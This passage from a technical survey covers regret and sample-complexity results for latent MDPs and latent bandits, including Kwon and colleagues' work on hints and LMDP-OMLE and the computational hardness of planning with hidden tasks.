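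Li and Stoltz prove regret of order T^(7/8) over T rounds, up to logarithmic factors. The benchmark is a player who knows the model and infers the hidden state from the contexts alone, without using past rewards. Their proof requires the influence of old states on the current belief to fade. In a latent bandit it does not fade, since the first reward of an episode is as informative about the task as the latest one. The learner's past actions also affect which rewards it has seen, which complicates the estimates, so Li and Stoltz update the reward parameters only at intervals.

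In a simpler model, where the expected reward depends on the belief about the hidden state given the contexts instead of on the state itself, they obtain regret of order T^(3/4), or √T if the belief is known. Halving the average regret per round takes four times as many rounds at the √T rate, 16 times as many at T^(3/4) and 256 times as many at T^(7/8).

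## 2023: A noisy hint before acting, and regret of order K^(2/3)

In their 2023 paper on prospective side information, Kwon and colleagues study learners that get a hint before the first action. The learner can use this hint to choose its actions, whereas a label that arrives after the episode helps only with learning. The hint depends on the task but usually doesn't identify it. In their example, an agent has to reach a goal whose location changes between episodes. Without a hint, even the best policy may often miss the goal, but a hint could indicate the area it is in.

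They prove that, with such hints, a near-optimal policy can be learned in a number of episodes polynomial in M. If the hints are weak, however, regret must grow like K^(2/3) unless its constant is exponential in M.

### How informative the hint is

Let P(i|m) be the probability of hint i in task m. Under a belief b, hint i has probability P_b(i) = Σ_m b(m)P(i|m). The hint has strength α if, for every two beliefs b and c,

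TV(P_b, P_c) ≥ α · TV(b, c).

For example, a hint that is the task's true label with probability α and a uniformly random label otherwise has strength exactly α. With two tasks and α = 0.2, such a hint is right 60% of the time.

The condition covers mixtures of tasks as well as single tasks. If one task's hint distribution is the average of two others', as with the reward probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 in an earlier example, α is zero even though all the tasks have different hint distributions. A positive α requires the M hint distributions to be linearly independent, so there must be at least M possible hints.

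Hints also raise the benchmark, because V★ is now the value of the best policy that sees them. In the two-action example, a player with a 60% reliable hint should start with a if the hint is "task 1" and with b if it is "task 2", then repeat the action after a reward and switch if there is none. This earns 1.37 after a "task 1" hint and 1.26 after a "task 2" hint, an average of 1.315, compared with 1.28 without hints.

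### Why methods for revealing POMDPs don't apply

In *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?*, Liu, Chung and colleagues (2022) study weakly revealing POMDPs, in which the observations that follow a hidden state carry some information about it. They prove that optimistic maximum likelihood estimation (OMLE) learns a near-optimal policy for these POMDPs in a polynomial number of episodes. OMLE keeps every model that explains the data nearly as well as the best one, then plays the policy with the highest value under any of those models.

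A hint given only at the start does not satisfy this condition. If we write the problem as a POMDP with hidden state (s, m, i), where the hint i stays visible throughout, two hidden states with the same s and i but different tasks m produce the same observation, and seeing the hint again adds no information. Keeping (s, m) as the hidden state and including the hint in every observation does not give a valid POMDP, because a POMDP assumes that observations at different steps are independent given the hidden states, and the hint is the same at every step.

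The difficulty disappears for a blind policy, one that ignores the hint when choosing actions. It then makes no difference whether the hint arrives before or after the episode, so the learner can treat it as a noisy label received at the end. Kwon and colleagues show that OMLE, restricted to blind policies, has regret of order

(M^(3/2)H²/α) √(SAK log|Θ|)

relative to the best blind policy, up to logarithms, when each step pays at most 1. Here |Θ| is the number of candidate models. Its logarithm grows roughly like the number of unknown probabilities, which is M(S²A + SAZ + I) for Z possible rewards and I possible hints.

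This is square-root regret with no exponential factor, but it is measured against a benchmark that is too low. In the two-action example, the best blind policy earns 0.035 less per episode than the best policy that uses the hint, which adds up to 35,000 over a million episodes.

### Hints that help only when exploring is expensive

Even a weak hint can help a learner solve the combination lock from the 2021 lower bound. The three-digit version is hard only because its three tasks are equally likely. Suppose a hint changes their probabilities to 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31. If the learner's first action is right, it falls into the sink only in task 3, so with probability 0.31, whereas after any other first action it falls only in task 1, so with probability 0.36. At the second step, it falls in task 2 if its action is right and in task 1 if it is wrong, and these tasks also have different probabilities.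 The learner can therefore find the digits one at a time if it has enough episodes with this hint to measure differences of a few percentage points.

The lower bound of Kwon and colleagues makes such episodes costly to use. Their M tasks fall into three groups:

- Half of the tasks are easy. Each has its own opening action that pays 1, and every other opening action pays nothing.
- A quarter form a lock with a code of M/4 digits.
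- The remaining quarter are decoys.

In the lock tasks and decoys, the learner must start with one of about A/3 exploratory actions, which lead to one of two rows of states. The code works only in the first row, and in a lock task only one exploratory action can lead there, with probability ε. The decoys compensate for this, so when all these tasks are equally likely, the learner reaches each row half the time, whichever exploratory action it chose. Entering the right code in the right lock task gives a reward of 1. Otherwise, the learner gets a reward of 1 with probability ⅛ when it leaves the row.

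There are also two kinds of hint. In at least a quarter of episodes the hint is blank, and the task is then a lock task or a decoy, with every lock task and decoy equally likely. The best play in this case is the right exploratory action followed by the code, but it earns only about ε/M more than other sequences. Any other hint makes one easy task at least 50% likely and slightly changes the probabilities of the lock tasks and decoys, by a relative amount of order α. The best play is then the easy task's own action, which earns at least ½ on average.

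The learner needs the code after blank hints, but the tilt that would help to find it is present only after the other hints. It has three options, shown here without constants:

| Option | Episodes used | Loss in each | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the code after blank hints | (A/3)^(M/4)/ε² | ε/M | (A/3)^(M/4)/(Mε) |
| Explore after informative hints | A/(α²ε²) | at least ⅛ | A/(α²ε²) |
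| Never look for the code | K | ε/M | Kε/M |

The number of episodes in the second row comes from the KL divergence. One exploratory episode after an informative hint provides evidence of order (αε)², so the learner needs about 1/(α²ε²) such episodes for each exploratory action. No algorithm can do better than the best option, up to constants and factors polynomial in M.

When M is large, searching after blank hints is out of the question. For a given K, the hardest choice of ε makes the other two options equally expensive. Leaving out factors of M,

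A/(α²ε²) = Kε, so ε = (A/(α²K))^(1/3),

and the regret is at least of order

(A/α²)^(1/3) K^(2/3).

This is the same trade-off as in the explore-then-commit calculation, except that ε now belongs to the environment and the learner can't choose it.

The full bound is the smaller of this expression and A^(cM)√K, for a constant c > 0. The square-root expression is smaller once K is large enough, so the result doesn't rule out square-root regret with a factor exponential in M. With 40 tasks, 30 actions and α = 0.0005, the square-root expression becomes smaller only after about 7 × 10¹³ episodes, ignoring constants.

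The theorem also requires α to be below 1/(256√M), which is about 0.001 for 16 tasks. It therefore doesn't cover stronger hints, such as one that is right 60% of the time. When α = 1, the hint reveals the task, so the problem splits into M ordinary MDPs and square-root regret is possible.

Kwon and colleagues partly based this construction on the K^(2/3) lower bound of Chen and colleagues for POMDPs, where the learner must give up reward to get informative observations. Here the learner gets the hint without giving up reward, but exploring still loses reward because, whenever the hint would help the learner explore, it also makes a much better alternative available.

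A blind player doesn't lose reward by exploring. If all M tasks are equally likely, an easy task's action gives it a reward of 1 with probability only 1/M, while exploring yields about 1/16, so with more than 16 tasks it would explore anyway. This explains how square-root regret can be possible relative to the best blind policy but require an exponential constant relative to the best policy overall.

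### What the exponent costs

Leaving out the constants, the two rates compare as follows:

| Episodes K | √K | K^(2/3) |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 10⁹ | 32,000 | 1 million |
| 10¹² | 1 million | 100 million |

To bring the average loss down to 0.001 per episode, a learner needs a million episodes at the first rate and a billion at the second. A website with a million visits a day would take one day to reach the first number and almost three years to reach the second.

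The K^(2/3) rate is a worst case over environments, and the worst environment changes with K. In any one environment ε is fixed, so the regret from finding the code is fixed too, and a learner that has found the code can play well from then on.

The result is stronger than the earlier example by Dann and colleagues, in which one algorithm had a good PAC guarantee but poor regret, because here the gap is a property of the problem. A polynomial number of episodes is enough to find a good policy, as the next algorithm shows, but no algorithm can have square-root regret with a polynomial constant.

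### Exploring while ignoring the hint

Kwon and colleagues match the exponent with a learner that explores first and then commits to a policy. It explores only with blind policies, but the policy it commits to uses the hint.

It isn't obvious that this can work, because a model that is accurate under blind policies may be inaccurate under policies that use the hint. Suppose there are 1,000 possible hints, and the learner's model predicts the hint and the episode together to within 0.001 in total variation distance under every blind policy. A policy that uses the hint may behave differently after each one. If the model is wrong about a different behaviour after each hint, the errors can add up to 1,000 × 0.001 = 1. This is the largest possible total variation distance, so the guarantee is worthless.

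The learner therefore needs a stricter test of when to stop exploring. Kwon and colleagues adapt one from Huang, Liang and Yang (2023), in *Provably Efficient UCB-type Algorithms For Learning Predictive State Representations*, whose method explores by following bonuses and stops when no policy can collect much more. Before each episode, the learner does the following:

1. It finds the models whose likelihood, given all past hints and episodes, is close to the highest, and picks any one of them.
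2. For each possible history, it uses this model to calculate the probability of every hint given that history, as if it hadn't seen the hint. This list of probabilities, v, stands in for the belief, since a hint of positive strength has a different distribution under every belief.
3. It gives each history a bonus of √(vᵀΛ⁻¹v). The matrix Λ is a multiple of the identity plus the sum of uuᵀ over the lists u from past episodes that had the same state and action at the same step. The bonus is large if those episodes involved few similar beliefs.
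4. It finds the blind policy with the largest expected total bonus. If this total is below a threshold, it stops and computes the best hint-using policy for the model. Otherwise it plays the blind policy for one episode and records the hint along with what happened.

Counting visits to a state-action pair would not be enough, because the learner may have visited a pair many times under one belief and never under another.

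The test covers policies that use the hint because, once the hint is fixed, such a policy follows a single rule that makes no further use of it. That rule is itself a blind policy, so its total bonus is below the threshold too. Kwon and colleagues show that hint i contributes an error proportional to this bonus times max_m P(i|m), the hint's probability in the task where it is most common. Summed over all hints,

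Σ_i max_m P(i|m) ≤ Σ_i Σ_m P(i|m) = M.

The errors therefore add up to a factor of M, however many hints there are. The number of hints affects how much data the learner needs only through log|Θ|.

The learner finds a policy within ε of the best after a number of episodes of order

M⁸H⁴SA log|Θ| / (α⁶ε²),

up to logarithms. (This is the bound in the theorem, but putting the paper's threshold into its proof gives M⁹.) Halving the strength of the hint multiplies the number by 64. The guarantee limits only the number of episodes, since searching all the plausible models and all the blind policies may take far too long to compute.

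The improvement over latent MDPs without hints appears only when there are many tasks. One example has 100 states, ten actions, 30 steps and 0-or-1 rewards, with the total reward rescaled to at most 1 and a hint that is the true label with probability 0.2 and random otherwise. For ten tasks, the formula gives about 10²⁴/ε² episodes, more than the lower bound of 10²⁰/ε² without hints. For 20 tasks, it gives about 7 × 10²⁶/ε², well below the lower bound without hints of about 10³⁴/ε².

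Committing to the resulting policy for the remaining episodes gives regret of order

(M⁸H⁴SA log|Θ| / α⁶)^(1/3) K^(2/3).

The upper bound matches the lower bound only in its dependence on K. As the hint gets weaker, the upper bound grows like 1/α² and the lower bound like 1/α^(2/3), so at α = 0.001 the dependence on α alone makes them differ by a factor of 10,000. The lower bound also doesn't grow with S or H. No later paper appears to have narrowed these gaps or determined how strong a hint must be to allow regret of order √K.

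The closest later setting is Li and Stoltz's bandit. There, the learner gets fresh evidence before every action about a state that may have changed, rather than one hint about a task that stays the same.

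## 2024: Learning with no assumption on the tasks

All the methods so far for short episodes rely on help, such as labels, a good starting model, shared transitions or a hint. When the tasks have different, random transitions and the learner has no help, the methods known before 2024 could need on the order of A^H episodes. A learner that picks actions at random plays any particular sequence of H actions on average once in A^H episodes, which is about 2 × 10¹⁴ for three actions and 30 steps. The 2021 lower bound of Kwon and colleagues is far smaller, and for a fixed number of tasks it does not grow with H.

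Kwon and colleagues proved that the exponential dependence on H is avoidable. For any fixed M and any set of tasks, a number of episodes polynomial in S, A, H and 1/ε is enough to find a policy within ε of the best. The polynomial is enormous, and the guarantee covers only the final policy.

### Why matching moments fails

The methods for reward-mixing MDPs fail here because, when the transitions differ between tasks, different exploratory policies mix the tasks in different proportions. In the earlier example, one policy reached a room 90% of the time in task 1 and 10% in task 2, while another reached it equally often in both. Even if the tasks are equally likely, the learner can't correct for this difference, because the proportions depend on each task's transitions, which the data may not determine.

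Methods for POMDPs, by contrast, need a set of tests, known in advance, whose outcomes determine the belief about the hidden state. The rank conditions in the 2021 work on separated tasks are an example of this requirement. The 2024 learning guarantee of Chen and colleagues relies on such a method, which works there because they assume separated tasks and long episodes. In a general latent MDP, the learner doesn't know which tests to use, and a suitable set may not exist.

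Kwon and colleagues solve this by comparing candidate models under the same exploratory policy. A correct model must predict the rewards that this policy finds in a state, whatever the mix of tasks when the policy reaches it, so the learner never has to know the mix.

### OMLE on an ordinary MDP

Their algorithm builds on OMLE, the method that Liu and colleagues used for weakly revealing POMDPs. OMLE is easiest to follow in an ordinary MDP, where it starts with a set Θ of candidate models that includes the true one. After each round of episodes, it computes every candidate's log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability that the candidate assigns to all the data so far. The candidates whose log-likelihood is within β of the highest form the confidence set.

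Over J rounds, a learner that accepts a failure probability of η can set β = log(J|Θ|/η). The ratio of a wrong model's likelihood to the true model's averages 1 over data generated by the true model. By Markov's inequality, this ratio exceeds J|Θ|/η with probability at most η/(J|Θ|). These probabilities sum to at most η over all models and rounds, so the learner discards the true model with probability at most η. For a million candidate models, 1,000 rounds and η = 0.01, β is about 25.

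A wrong model can also survive, but it can't be very wrong about a policy that the learner has played often. After n episodes with a policy, every surviving model predicts that policy's episodes to within about 2√(β/n) in total variation distance, with high probability. With β = 25 and a million episodes, the bound is about 0.01.

*Optimistic MLE* (Liu, 2022) extends OMLE to a much broader class of problems, including many predictive state representations. *Partially Observable RL with B-Stability* (2022) proves that OMLE needs fewer episodes than earlier analyses suggested.

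Kwon and colleagues' learner looks for a policy for which two surviving models give noticeably different distributions over whole episodes, whereas OMLE usually chooses the policy with the highest value under any surviving model. At least one of the two models must be wrong about this policy, so the learner plays it for n episodes and updates the confidence set. When no such policy remains, all surviving models give nearly the same distribution for every policy. The true model is one of them, so the best policy for any surviving model is close to optimal.

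### Counting the rounds

To bound the number of rounds, they use off-policy evaluation, which means predicting how one policy would perform from data that another policy collected. A website does this when it uses its logs to judge a recommendation rule it has never tried. Let ψ be the policy that collected the data and π the policy to evaluate. Write x_t for the state-action pair at step t. The coverage coefficient is

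C(ψ; π) = max P^π(x_t = x) / P^ψ(x_t = x),

where the maximum runs over all steps t and pairs x. It is 10 if ψ reaches every pair at least a tenth as often as π does, with equality somewhere. It is infinite if π can reach a pair that ψ never reaches.

Suppose a candidate model predicts each step of ψ, including the reward and next state, with an error of at most e in total variation distance. Kwon and colleagues prove that its error for whole episodes of π is at most 2C(ψ; π)He. With C = 10, H = 30 and e = 0.0001, the bound is 0.06.

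With unlimited data in each round, the surviving models would have no error on the policies already played. They could differ only on a policy that reaches some state-action pair at a step where no earlier policy reached it. There are HSA combinations of a step and a state-action pair, so the algorithm would stop after at most HSA rounds.

With finite data, each new policy must at least double the best probability so far of reaching some pair at some step. Otherwise, the earlier policies would cover the new one well enough that the surviving models would make similar predictions about it. For example, in the ordinary combination lock with three steps and ten actions, random play gets past the first step 10% of the time. A policy that takes the correct first action always gets past it, so the probability of reaching the second state rises tenfold.

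A probability of at least γ can double at most log₂(1/γ) times before it reaches 1. The true probabilities may be smaller than any fixed γ, so the proof replaces the true model with a slightly altered one in which every transition has probability at least γ. This changes the distribution over episodes by at most 2HSγ. With S = 15, A = 3, H = 30 and γ = 10⁻⁹, the change is less than one in a million. There are 1,350 combinations of step, state and action, and the probability for each can double about 30 times, so the algorithm stops after at most about 40,000 rounds.

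The resulting bound for ordinary MDPs is of order H⁶S²A² log|Θ|/ε², up to logarithmic factors, when the reward at each step is at most 1. This is much worse than the best bounds, which grow like SA. But the argument can be extended to latent MDPs, where the learner can't infer the hidden part from its observations.

### Why single steps are not enough

An obvious extension would require the data to cover every state-action pair in every task. Kwon and colleagues give an example in which this fails. There are three tasks, which we can take to be equally likely, with two actions and two steps. The first step pays as follows, where "or" means that the two rewards are equally likely:

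| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | −1 | −1 or 0 |
| Task 2 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| Task 3 | 0 or 1 | −1 or 0 |

Opening with action 1 therefore reveals whether the task is task 1, and opening with action 2 reveals whether it is task 2.

Suppose the data come from a policy that plays a random action first and then the other action. In every task, it plays each action half the time at each step, so the coverage coefficient for single steps is at most 2. But it plays action 1 at the second step only after opening with action 2, and opening with action 2 doesn't distinguish task 1 from task 3.

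Suppose these episodes show that action 1's second-step reward averages 0 over tasks 1 and 3. The reward might be 1 in task 1 and −1 in task 3, or the other way round, and no amount of this data can show which. A policy that starts with action 1, repeats it after a reward of −1 and otherwise switches to action 2 would repeat action 1 only in task 1. If action 2's second-step reward averages 0 over tasks 2 and 3, the policy's expected second-step reward is ⅓ in the first case and −⅓ in the second.

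The missing data are episodes in which action 1 occurs twice. In a latent MDP, an early observation changes how to interpret a later one, so the data must cover combinations of steps within an episode.

### Policies in segments

Covering every combination of H steps would bring back the factor A^H. Kwon and colleagues show that combinations of up to 2M − 1 steps are enough, the same number as for moments in reward-mixing MDPs.

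The learner collects data with segmented policies. A segmented policy has up to d = 2M − 1 checkpoints, time steps where it switches from one policy to another. The new policy starts without any memory of the episode so far. At a checkpoint, the learner either follows the policy it was already using or picks an action uniformly at random. In the three-task example, picking random actions at both steps produces each of the four action sequences, including taking action 1 twice, with probability 1/4.

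Let ψ now stand for a list of policies ψ_0, …, ψ_d, one for each segment. Let ν be the segmented policy built from this list with a particular choice of checkpoints and random actions, and let o be what happens at those checkpoints: the states, actions, rewards and next states. The coverage coefficient for latent MDPs is

C(ψ; π) = max P_m^π(o) / P_m^ν(o),

where the maximum runs over the tasks m, the choices of checkpoints and random actions, and the possible observations o. The learner can't compute this number because it never sees the task. Only the proof uses it.

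The off-policy evaluation lemma states that the total variation distance between two models' distributions over whole episodes of π is at most

M · C(ψ; π) · Σ TV_ν(o).

Here TV_ν(o) is the distance between the models' predictions of o under ν, and the sum runs over all choices of checkpoints and random actions. The policy π may use the whole history, but the right-hand side involves at most 2M − 1 steps of any episode.

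Random actions match those of π at all d checkpoints with probability A^(−d), and at all H steps of the episode with probability A^(−H). With two tasks, three actions and 30 steps, these probabilities are 1 in 27 and about 1 in 2 × 10¹⁴. Between checkpoints, the policies only have to reach the right states.

### How the proof handles the unknown mix

The proof extends the 2022 induction for reward-mixing MDPs, which compared two models with M tasks each. At each recorded step, it subtracted the smallest probability among the 2M tasks, so at least one task dropped out. When transitions differ between tasks, the subtraction also has to account for how likely the player is to reach the current state under each task.

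Let P_m(s_t) be the probability that ψ_0 reaches state s_t at step t in task m. The proof writes the probability of one step as

P_m(r_t, s_{t+1}|s_t, a_t) = [P_m(s_{t+1}) / P_m(s_t)] × b_m.

If ψ_0 is memoryless, b_m is proportional to a backward probability, the chance that a player now in s_{t+1} came from s_t by taking action a_t and receiving r_t. The proof then writes each b_m as its smallest value among the 2M tasks plus a remainder.

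In the part with the smallest value, b_m is the same for every task. When we multiply the fractions over several steps, each numerator cancels with the next denominator, leaving only the probability of reaching the latest state. The weight w_m therefore becomes w_mP_m(s_t). These weights describe the mix of tasks when ψ_0 reaches that state. In the room example, they are 0.45 and 0.05 for the first policy and equal for the second. The learner doesn't know the weights, but both models have to predict the same data from ψ_0.

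In the remainder, the task with the smallest b_m has zero weight and drops out. The proof places a checkpoint there and continues with the next policy. The two models have 2M tasks in total, so this can happen at most 2M − 1 times before only one task is left.

### Testing with memoryless policies

The final policy must use memory, but Kwon and colleagues prove that the learner can test its models using only memoryless policies. The two-action example from the first section shows how this is possible. The best policy there plays a, repeats it after a reward and otherwise switches to b. Its value is the sum of three probabilities:

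- a gives a reward at the first step: 0.50.
- Playing a twice gives two rewards: 0.41.
- Playing a and then b gives a reward only at the second step: 0.37.

The total is 1.28. The learner can measure all three numbers with policies that fix both actions in advance.

The same holds in general if the measurements are exact, because along any one history even a history-dependent policy plays a fixed sequence of actions. With estimated probabilities, however, adding up the errors over all action sequences could multiply them by A^H. The lemma gives a bound that isn't exponential in H. If two models agree to within ε₀ under every memoryless policy, they agree under every history-dependent policy to within

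M(2H²)^d (MSA)^d ε₀.

For M = 2, S = 15, A = 3 and H = 60, this multiplies the error by about 5 × 10¹⁷, compared with 4 × 10²⁸ for A^H. At H = 30, however, A^H is smaller.

The proof relies on each task being an ordinary MDP. In a given task, some memoryless policy is therefore the best way to get from one state to another in a given number of steps. A segmented policy that draws from these memoryless policies at random thus covers every history-dependent policy reasonably well.

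### The LMDP-OMLE algorithm

The full algorithm, LMDP-OMLE, keeps a list of test policies, which at first contains only the policy that acts at random. After an initial batch of random episodes, each round has four steps:

1. Search the confidence set for two models and a memoryless policy on which they disagree by more than a threshold. If there are none, stop and return the best history-dependent policy for any surviving model.
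2. Add the memoryless policy to the list.
3. Form every segmented policy that combines the new policy with others on the list, for every choice of up to 2M − 1 checkpoints and random actions. Play each one for n episodes.
4. Update the confidence set with all the data.

Step 3 is a lot of work. With two tasks and 30 steps, there are 34,280 ways to choose up to three checkpoints and decide which of them get a random action. With 100 policies on the list, there are also a million ways to fill the first three segments (the fourth is always random).

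The same doubling argument gives the number of rounds, with a different quantity in place of the probability of reaching a pair. In each round, the new policy must, in some task, more than double the best probability so far of getting from one particular state to another in a given number of steps. Otherwise, segments of the earlier test policies would already cover the new policy, and the surviving models would agree about it. There are M tasks, S² pairs of states and up to H steps between them, so the number of rounds is of order MS²H, times a logarithm. This bound holds even though the learner can't tell in which task the probability doubled.

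### How many episodes it takes

The main theorem assumes that H is more than 2M, that there are finitely many possible rewards and that each step pays at most 1. With high probability, LMDP-OMLE then finds a policy within ε of the best after a number of episodes of order

(M⁴S⁶A⁴H⁷ℓ)^(2M−1) · M⁴H² log(J|Θ|/η) / ε²,

where ℓ = log(MSAH/ε) and J is the number of rounds. The condition on H excludes only short episodes, for which A^H is at most A^(2M) anyway.

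For two tasks, the exponent 2M − 1 is 3, so the main factor is

M¹²S¹⁸A¹²H²¹ℓ³.

The 18 powers of S come from three sources, each of which contributes six: the number of ways to combine the test policies, the number of episodes for each combination, and the extra accuracy needed to pass from memoryless to history-dependent policies. The 12 powers of A come from the second and third of these. The factor log|Θ| adds at least another S²A, which brings the totals to S²⁰ and A¹³. (The proof counts the combinations of test policies but not the choices of checkpoints, which would add a further factor of up to (2H)^(2M−1).)

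With S = 15, A = 3 and H = 30, the formula gives about 5 × 10⁶⁵/ε² episodes even without log|Θ| and the other logarithms, far more than A^H/ε². Ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is smaller than A^H/ε² only when episodes are longer than about 170 steps. Its value is therefore theoretical. It proves that the number of episodes needed to learn a latent MDP with few tasks does not grow exponentially with episode length.

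### In what sense the bounds match

Kwon and colleagues describe their upper bound as matching the lower bound "up to polynomial factors". Both bounds are polynomials in S and A raised to a power of order M, and both grow like 1/ε², up to logarithms. This confirms their 2021 conjecture for any fixed M, again up to logarithms. But the exponents differ greatly. The table compares them with those of EM², the 2022 method for tasks that share their transitions.

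| Tasks M | Lower bound: S and A | EM²: S and A | LMDP-OMLE: S | LMDP-OMLE: A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 20 | 13 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 32 | 21 |
| 5 | 5 | 9 | 56 | 37 |

With two tasks, doubling the number of states multiplies the lower bound by 4 and the upper bound by about a million. The number of episodes needed could be anywhere between the two bounds. The proof of the upper bound uses several loose estimates that a finer analysis might tighten, so the comparison with EM² doesn't show that different transitions make the problem this much harder.

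### What the theorem leaves out

The learner has to know M or an upper bound on it, because this number determines the candidate models and the number of checkpoints. An upper bound works because some tasks in a model can have a weight of zero, but each unnecessary task raises the exponent of S by 12 and that of A by 8.

The theorem doesn't bound computing time either. Each round requires a search over pairs of models and memoryless policies. With S = 15 and A = 3, a grid of candidate models with only ten values for each transition probability would have more than 10⁵⁰⁰ members. The paper contains no experiments, and its conclusion describes practical methods as an unexplored challenge. One suggestion is to look for problems in which far fewer than 2M − 1 checkpoints are enough.

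There is also no square-root regret bound. LMDP-OMLE chooses policies that models disagree about, regardless of their reward, and then interrupts them with random actions. Exploring first and then committing gives regret of order K^(2/3), but the constant is so large that the bound is uninformative in the example until K exceeds 10⁶².

Playing more rewarding policies during exploration would not fix this alone, because the off-policy evaluation lemma applies only to data from segmented policies. A learner with low regret must spend most of its episodes on nearly optimal policies, which generally use the whole history and can't take random actions often without losing too much reward. The conference version of the paper, by Kwon and colleagues, leaves to future work whether a similar lemma holds for data from such policies.

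They also ask whether any algorithm can achieve regret of order √K with a constant of the form poly(S, A)^M. The 2023 lower bound for learners with weak hints doesn't rule this out, since it allows √K regret when the constant is exponential in M. No paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to have answered the question or lowered the exponents in the theorem.

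## 2012 to 2024: The cost of computing a policy when the tasks are known

Regret bounds for latent MDPs depend on the number of episodes but don't include computing time. L-UCRL, for example, calls a planning oracle before every episode, and its bound leaves out the oracle's running time. Kwon and colleagues ran experiments with 15 states, three actions, 30 steps and rewards of 0 or 1. An exact oracle that worked backwards through every possible history would have had to consider about 10⁵⁸ histories, so they used a heuristic.

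Better learning algorithms can't remove this computational difficulty. If a learner could find a near-optimal policy in polynomial time, someone who already knew the tasks could simulate episodes for it, with labels if necessary, and use the policy it returned. That would be a polynomial-time planning method, and there are strong reasons to think that none exists for all latent MDPs.

### Turning a logic puzzle into a planning problem

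Steimle and colleagues proved in 2021 that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard and that finding the best history-dependent policy is PSPACE-hard. Le Tallec had proved both results earlier, but Steimle and colleagues found them independently. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, and a fast method for a PSPACE-hard problem would do the same for every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

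The NP-hardness proof starts from 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list. A typical clause is "x₁ is true, or x₂ is true, or x₃ is false". The proof turns this problem into a latent MDP with one equally likely task for each clause and one state for each variable. In each variable's state, the player chooses "true" or "false". If the choice satisfies the current task's clause, the player moves to a winning state and earns 1. Otherwise the player moves to the next variable, and earns nothing if no variables are left.

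While the player is still choosing, it has learned only that its choices so far haven't satisfied the clause. Memory therefore doesn't help, and every deterministic policy amounts to one assignment. A policy earns 1 on average only if its assignment satisfies all N clauses. If no assignment does, no policy earns more than 1 − 1/N on average. A planner that could compute the best value with an error below 1/(2N) would solve the puzzle.

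In the proof of PSPACE-hardness, coin flips set some of the variables, and the player sees each result. The player's later choices can depend on the flips, so to win every time the player needs a good response to every sequence of flips, and 20 flips give about a million sequences. Deciding whether such a policy exists is the same as deciding whether a logical formula with "for all" and "there exists" is true, which is a standard PSPACE-hard problem.

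Chadès, Carwardine and colleagues (2012) had reached the same conclusion in *MOMDPs* from a different puzzle, in which a player must identify the true state of the world with a limited number of questions. They also showed that polynomial memory is enough to solve the planning problem. In the worst case, planning for a hidden task that never changes is therefore as hard as planning for a general POMDP with the same kind of finite horizon.

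Their application was the conservation of the Gouldian finch, a threatened Australian bird. Four experts had each supplied a model of how a population would respond to four management actions. With two visible states and the four models as tasks, an exact solver took 107 seconds to plan five steps, even though it exploited the visible state. *Fast tracking stationary MOMDPs for adaptive management problems*, a 2017 paper on the same kind of model, reports very slow convergence on all but trivial problems.

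### Rounding the belief

The hardness proofs rely on having many tasks. When there are only a few, a planner can use the belief, which consists of M probabilities, one per task, however long the history is.

The expected remaining reward of a fixed plan is Σ_m b(m)α_m, the average of its alpha vector under the belief b. If the remaining reward is between 0 and 1, changing the belief by d in total variation distance changes both this average and the value of the best plan by at most d. A planner can therefore compute values on a grid of beliefs and round to a nearby grid point after each step. With grid spacing ε_d, the rounding errors add up to about Hε_d over an episode. This matches the ε_dH² error that Kwon and colleagues give for point-based value iteration, after dividing by H to make the total reward at most 1.

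The stated running time is ε_d^(−O(M)) × HSA, where ε_d is the spacing of a grid over the task probabilities, M is the number of tasks, H is the number of steps, and S and A are the numbers of states and actions. For 30 steps and a total error of 0.01, the spacing must be about 1/3,000. Two tasks then need about 3,000 grid points, because one probability determines the other. Seven tasks may need up to 3,000⁶, or about 7 × 10²⁰.

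Practical point-based solvers avoid most of the grid by planning only for beliefs that they reach in simulated episodes. In a finch problem with 81 states and two tasks, Chadès and colleagues found that one such solver took 423 seconds to reach an error below 0.001, while a version that kept the visible state separate from the hidden task took 19 seconds. So assuming a planning oracle is fairly harmless for two or three tasks.

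### Policies without memory

Steimle and colleagues concentrate on memoryless policies because doctors can follow a guideline that depends only on a patient's current health. Their heuristic, Weight-Select-Update, computes such a policy by working backwards from the last step and choosing in each state the action with the highest value averaged over the tasks. It uses the original task weights for this average, but those weights can be wrong for a particular state.

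Suppose task 1 has weight 0.8 and task 2 has weight 0.2, and the player reaches a room with probability 0.1 in task 1 and 0.9 in task 2. There, one action gives a reward of 1 only in task 1, and the other gives a reward of 1 only in task 2. Weight-Select-Update chooses the action for task 1, which yields an average reward of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The other action would yield 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, because a player who has reached the room is probably in task 2. The right weights depend on the player's earlier choices, which a backward calculation has not yet determined.

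Mixed-integer programming, a standard optimisation method that allows yes-or-no variables, can find the best memoryless policy exactly. Let z_t(s,a) be 1 if the policy takes action a in state s at step t, and 0 otherwise, with exactly one action chosen for each state and step. Let v_{m,t}(s) be the policy's value from there in task m, and let B be a large constant. The program maximises the average starting value subject to

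v_{m,t}(s) ≤ r̄_m(s,a) + Σ_{s′} T_m(s′|s,a) v_{m,t+1}(s′) + B(1 − z_t(s,a)).

For the chosen action, the last term is zero, so the value can't exceed the return from that action. For every other action, B keeps the constraint from limiting the value. Because z doesn't depend on m, the policy has to take the same action in every task.

A problem with 15 states, three actions and 30 steps has 1,350 yes-or-no variables. Steimle and colleagues found even small random problems hard to solve this way. *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming* (Su and Petrik, 2024) presents a method that starts from an existing policy and improves the actions at one time step while holding the others fixed. The method weights each task by the probability that the current policy reaches the state in that task, which corrects the error in the room example. No update makes the policy worse,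 but the method may stop at a local maximum.

The proof in the first section that some memoryless policy earns at least V★/M also gives a fast way to find one. The method is to solve the M tasks as ordinary MDPs, multiply each solution's value in its own task by that task's weight, and play the solution with the largest result. Finding the best memoryless policy, however, is NP-hard.

With M tasks, a memoryless player cannot in general be guaranteed more than 1/M of what a player with memory can earn. Suppose M equally likely tasks each start in a different state and then move to the same second state, where a different one of M actions gives a reward of 1 in each task. A player who remembers the starting state always earns 1. A memoryless player has to guess the task and earns 1/M on average. Steimle and colleagues use the two-task version to show that memory can matter, although it made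 little difference in their random test problems.

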